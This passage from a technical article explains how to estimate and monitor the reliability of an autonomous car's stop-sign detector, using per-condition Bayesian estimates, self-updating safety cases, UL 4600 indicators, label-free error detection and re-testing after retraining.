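If it rains on one night in five, the expected success at night is 0.2 × 0.925 + 0.8 × 0.984, or about 0.972. In a city where it rains every other night, the same counts give 0.955. Engineers can estimate the effect of moving to a new city before driving there, if rain there is similar to rain in the old city.

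The expected value, like belief, is not a cautious bound. After 498 signs without a miss, the expected value is 0.998, which seems to meet the stop-sign target, but under the method's assumptions there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.002.

### What the overall figure hid

*CUBICS* first tested the method on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 observations, the estimates were close to the true rates, though they were more uncertain for the rarer situations. A second, harder test used YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. The table shows how many of the people in the validation images YOLOv12 found.

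| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain at night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The overall figure is nearly accurate for a clear day, but the figure for fog at dawn or dusk is much lower. That figure comes from only 22 people, several of whom may be in the same image. If the 22 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of people found in such fog would be about 8% to 45%, so the weakness is probably real. The paper nevertheless groups this situation with those where performance looks adequate and the only problem is too little data. A result of 0.25 is hardly adequate, and excluding such fog from the ODD seems the right first response.

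Averaging across the situations gave the same expected value as pooling all the images, 0.653, because the same images determined how often each situation occurred. But the uncertainty was 21 times higher because the average accounted for the situations with little data.

The assumed starting probability a had almost no effect where data was plentiful, but it mattered more where data was scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 left the clear-day estimate at 0.650 but moved the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, so the expected success of 0.33 for that condition comes entirely from the assumed starting value of 0.5. This estimate avoids a firm conclusion from one truck, but a cautious engineer would choose a lower starting value.

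Misjudging the conditions is more dangerous. In another test, the researchers moved some of the clear-day results into other situations, as a faulty weather classifier would. This inflated the estimates, most of all where there was little data. Based on the counts in the table, moving only 1% of the clear-day results to fog at dawn or dusk would raise the expected success there from 0.25 to about 0.51. By the paper's own formula, the uncertainty would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be both too high and too certain. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that such errors do not lead to overconfidence.

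Old results also keep their full weight forever. Suppose the model has found 9,990 signs in one situation and missed 10. Germany then redesigns the sign, and the model misses 10 of the next 100. Its current miss rate is about 10%, but the estimate only rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Engineers could multiply old counts by, say, 0.9 every month, which would also raise the uncertainty when no new data arrives. They could use a drift signal such as SafeML to decide when to discount faster.

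The list of situations has two further limits. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would never have enough data. A situation that nobody listed has no count, so it cannot lower the average.

### Safety cases that update themselves

A new estimate helps only if someone compares it with the claim it supports. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, propose software that does this automatically. They store the safety case as a data structure in which claims link to the files that support them, such as test results, design models and proofs. Their method has seven steps. In the first five, which cover development, engineers plan, create and refine the safety case, verify the supporting files and evaluate the whole case. In the sixth, they choose which claims should depend on live data, and in the seventh, the software keeps re-evaluating those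 claims during operation.

Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to slow to 0.1 metres per second when it senses a fixed obstacle nearby. The argument that it will do so relies on a claim that the obstacle readings are sound. Every 50 milliseconds, the software checks that six values for the obstacle's position and speed lie within fixed ranges. If any value is out of range, the software marks that part of the safety case as invalid. The vehicle's own controller can consult this result and stop the vehicle, but the checking software never steers it.

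The readings came from a simulation. A range check would catch many sensor faults, but not a missing obstacle or a reading that freezes at a plausible distance. The software could recheck only a small part of a large safety case every 50 milliseconds, because evaluating 109 linked elements took 0.1 seconds and evaluating the 5,689 elements of the largest real collection took 4.1 seconds.

The links may be more useful between software releases. When an engineer changes a linked file, the software can rerun the checks and show which claims no longer have support. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a broader pattern of "continuous recertification", in which monitoring data prompts a new safety evaluation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) mentions research that lets software modify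 the argument itself after detecting a hazard. An assessor would then have to trust both the argument and the program that rewrites it.

### Indicators that trigger a review

Most developers could start with the safety performance indicators of UL 4600, which are measurements with limits tied to claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how these fit into a safety case. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as junctions that a car crossed without stopping. Leading indicators should give earlier warning. An example for the stop-sign component could be the share of signs that the model first reports less than 30 metres from the junction. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

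An indicator that stays within its limit does not prove the claim true. If an indicator crosses its limit, the operator's response depends on the added risk. The operator can slow the cars, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

Choosing the limit involves the same trade-off as choosing an alarm threshold. In the test, 115 of 100,000 signs went by without a warning. If reviewers check 10,000 signs a month, they should find 11 or 12 such misses on average. A limit of 20 would trigger a needless review about once in 70 months. If the miss rate doubled, the same limit would reveal the change in about three months out of four. If reviewers checked only 1,000 signs a month, a doubled rate would raise the average from about one miss to two, and nobody could tell that change from chance.

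*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a rule that lowers confidence quickly when a component performs poorly in operation. Its example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing, which gives a belief of 0.9558. In operation, an indicator checks windows of ten video frames and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Simply adding the results of a window with two violations to the old counts would lower belief only to 0.9551. The proposed rule adds the counts and then immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. Windows without violations restore belief slowly.

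After such a penalty, belief no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds, so it should be used to trigger a review but not to calculate the bound on missed signs. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a parked lorry could hide the same cones in several of them.

Ratiu and colleagues add indicators that show whether the other indicators work. One detects accidents that no leading indicator preceded. A second detects new violations that arrive before engineers have analysed the earlier ones, and a third detects violations that continue after the response. The third would fit the school-bus case. They had not yet tried these indicators on a fleet.

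### Find failures without labels

Herd and Heinemann's simulator supplied the true position of every cone. On the road, someone has to find out whether the model was right.

In shadow mode, the component runs in the car but does not influence it, so its failures cause no harm. *CUBICS* suggests collecting evidence this way. The human driver's behaviour can then serve as a rough label. If the driver stops at an empty junction where the model reports no sign, an engineer should look at the recording. Drivers also stop for other reasons, though, and sometimes miss signs themselves. If the model recognises a sign at 15 metres, software can also trace it back to the images from 40 metres in which the model missed it, but this does not work for a sign that the model never recognises.

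Disagreement between sensors can also indicate an error. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) compares the obstacles that two sensors report in the area both can see. If the numbers differ, one of the sensors has missed an obstacle or reported one that does not exist, but the comparison does not show which. *The Value of Disagreement* (2026) describes the same ambiguity when vehicles share observations. For instance, a late message can report a moving object's earlier position, so the vehicles disagree even though both saw it correctly. Comparison also cannot detect an error that both sources make, such as missing the same stop sign.

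People therefore have to review some recordings, including some that looked normal. Suppose that a fleet records a million approaches to junctions, half of which have a stop sign. The target of 0.002 then allows 1,000 signs missed without a warning. Software selects 2,000 suspicious recordings, and reviewers find 300 such misses among them. The other 998,000 recordings may contain more, so reviewers also check 5,000 of those at random. If they find no miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 600 misses in this group, at 95% confidence. The total is then at most about 900, which meets the target. For 99.99% confidence, they would have to check about 13,000 random recordings without finding a miss.

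Reviewers who see only the car's own images may miss the same half-hidden signs that the model missed. Evidence from outside the fleet avoids this problem. FOX 7 Austin reports that the Austin school district reviewed footage from its own buses and found that Waymo cars had illegally passed them 20 times.

### After retraining

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that if an update leaves a component's interface contract (what it guarantees to the rest of the system) unchanged, developers may need to reassess only that component. That would be risky for a learned model with monitors. A retrained stop-sign model can take the same images and give the same kind of answer but miss different signs. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, further training made an unchanged monitor catch a smaller share of the failures. The table lists what engineers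 should measure again after each kind of change.

| Change | Measure again | Can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Miss rate, joint detection rate and false alarms of the monitors, uncertainty wrapper bounds, conformal thresholds, ranges of internal values | GPS tests, estimate of driving outside the scope |
| New monitor or threshold | Joint detection rate, false alarms, time until an alarm | The model's own miss rate |
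| New camera | Everything that depends on images, including image-property ranges | GPS tests |
| New region | Frequency of each situation, completeness of the map, GPS reception, driving outside the scope | Results for situations that are truly the same |

Replaying labelled recordings from the fleet through the new model and all the monitors saves much of the driving. The recordings must exclude any that the developers used for training, and they must not consist only of the old model's failures. Otherwise, almost any new model would look better than the old one, and signs that only the new model misses would not appear. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it, so they cannot add the new model's counts to the old model's.

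### Monitoring outside research

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed works and 36 others, including preprints, company websites and tool documentation. It covered learned systems in many fields, so it is only indirect evidence about cars, and it excluded large language models and other foundation models. Declining model performance was the main motive for monitoring in the 36 other works (28%, against 13% in the peer-reviewed works). Safety violations were a less common motive there than in the peer-reviewed works (8% against 17%), and only two of the 36 described ways to monitor safety.

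The works most often mention the tools Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow. They collect measurements, display them and, in Evidently's case, detect changes in the data. A developer could use them to run indicators for the stop-sign component, but would have to supply the claims and the limits.

There is little evidence of how well the proposed methods work in practice. Of the 136 works, 18 included an evaluation in industry, 72 tested their proposals in a laboratory or an academic case study, and 32 offered a solution without evaluating it. Nearly 70% of the works outside the peer-reviewed literature mentioned no limitations.

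Nearly half of the works use methods that do not need true answers during operation. These methods are easier to install, but many detect changed data or low confidence instead of errors. Methods that need true answers may get them late, and Naveed and colleagues note that at least one work ignored this delay. If reviewers label images three months after the cars recorded them, a count of missed signs will show the effect of a redesigned stop sign three months late. Until then, engineers have to rely on signals that need no labels, such as a sudden rise in disagreements with the map.
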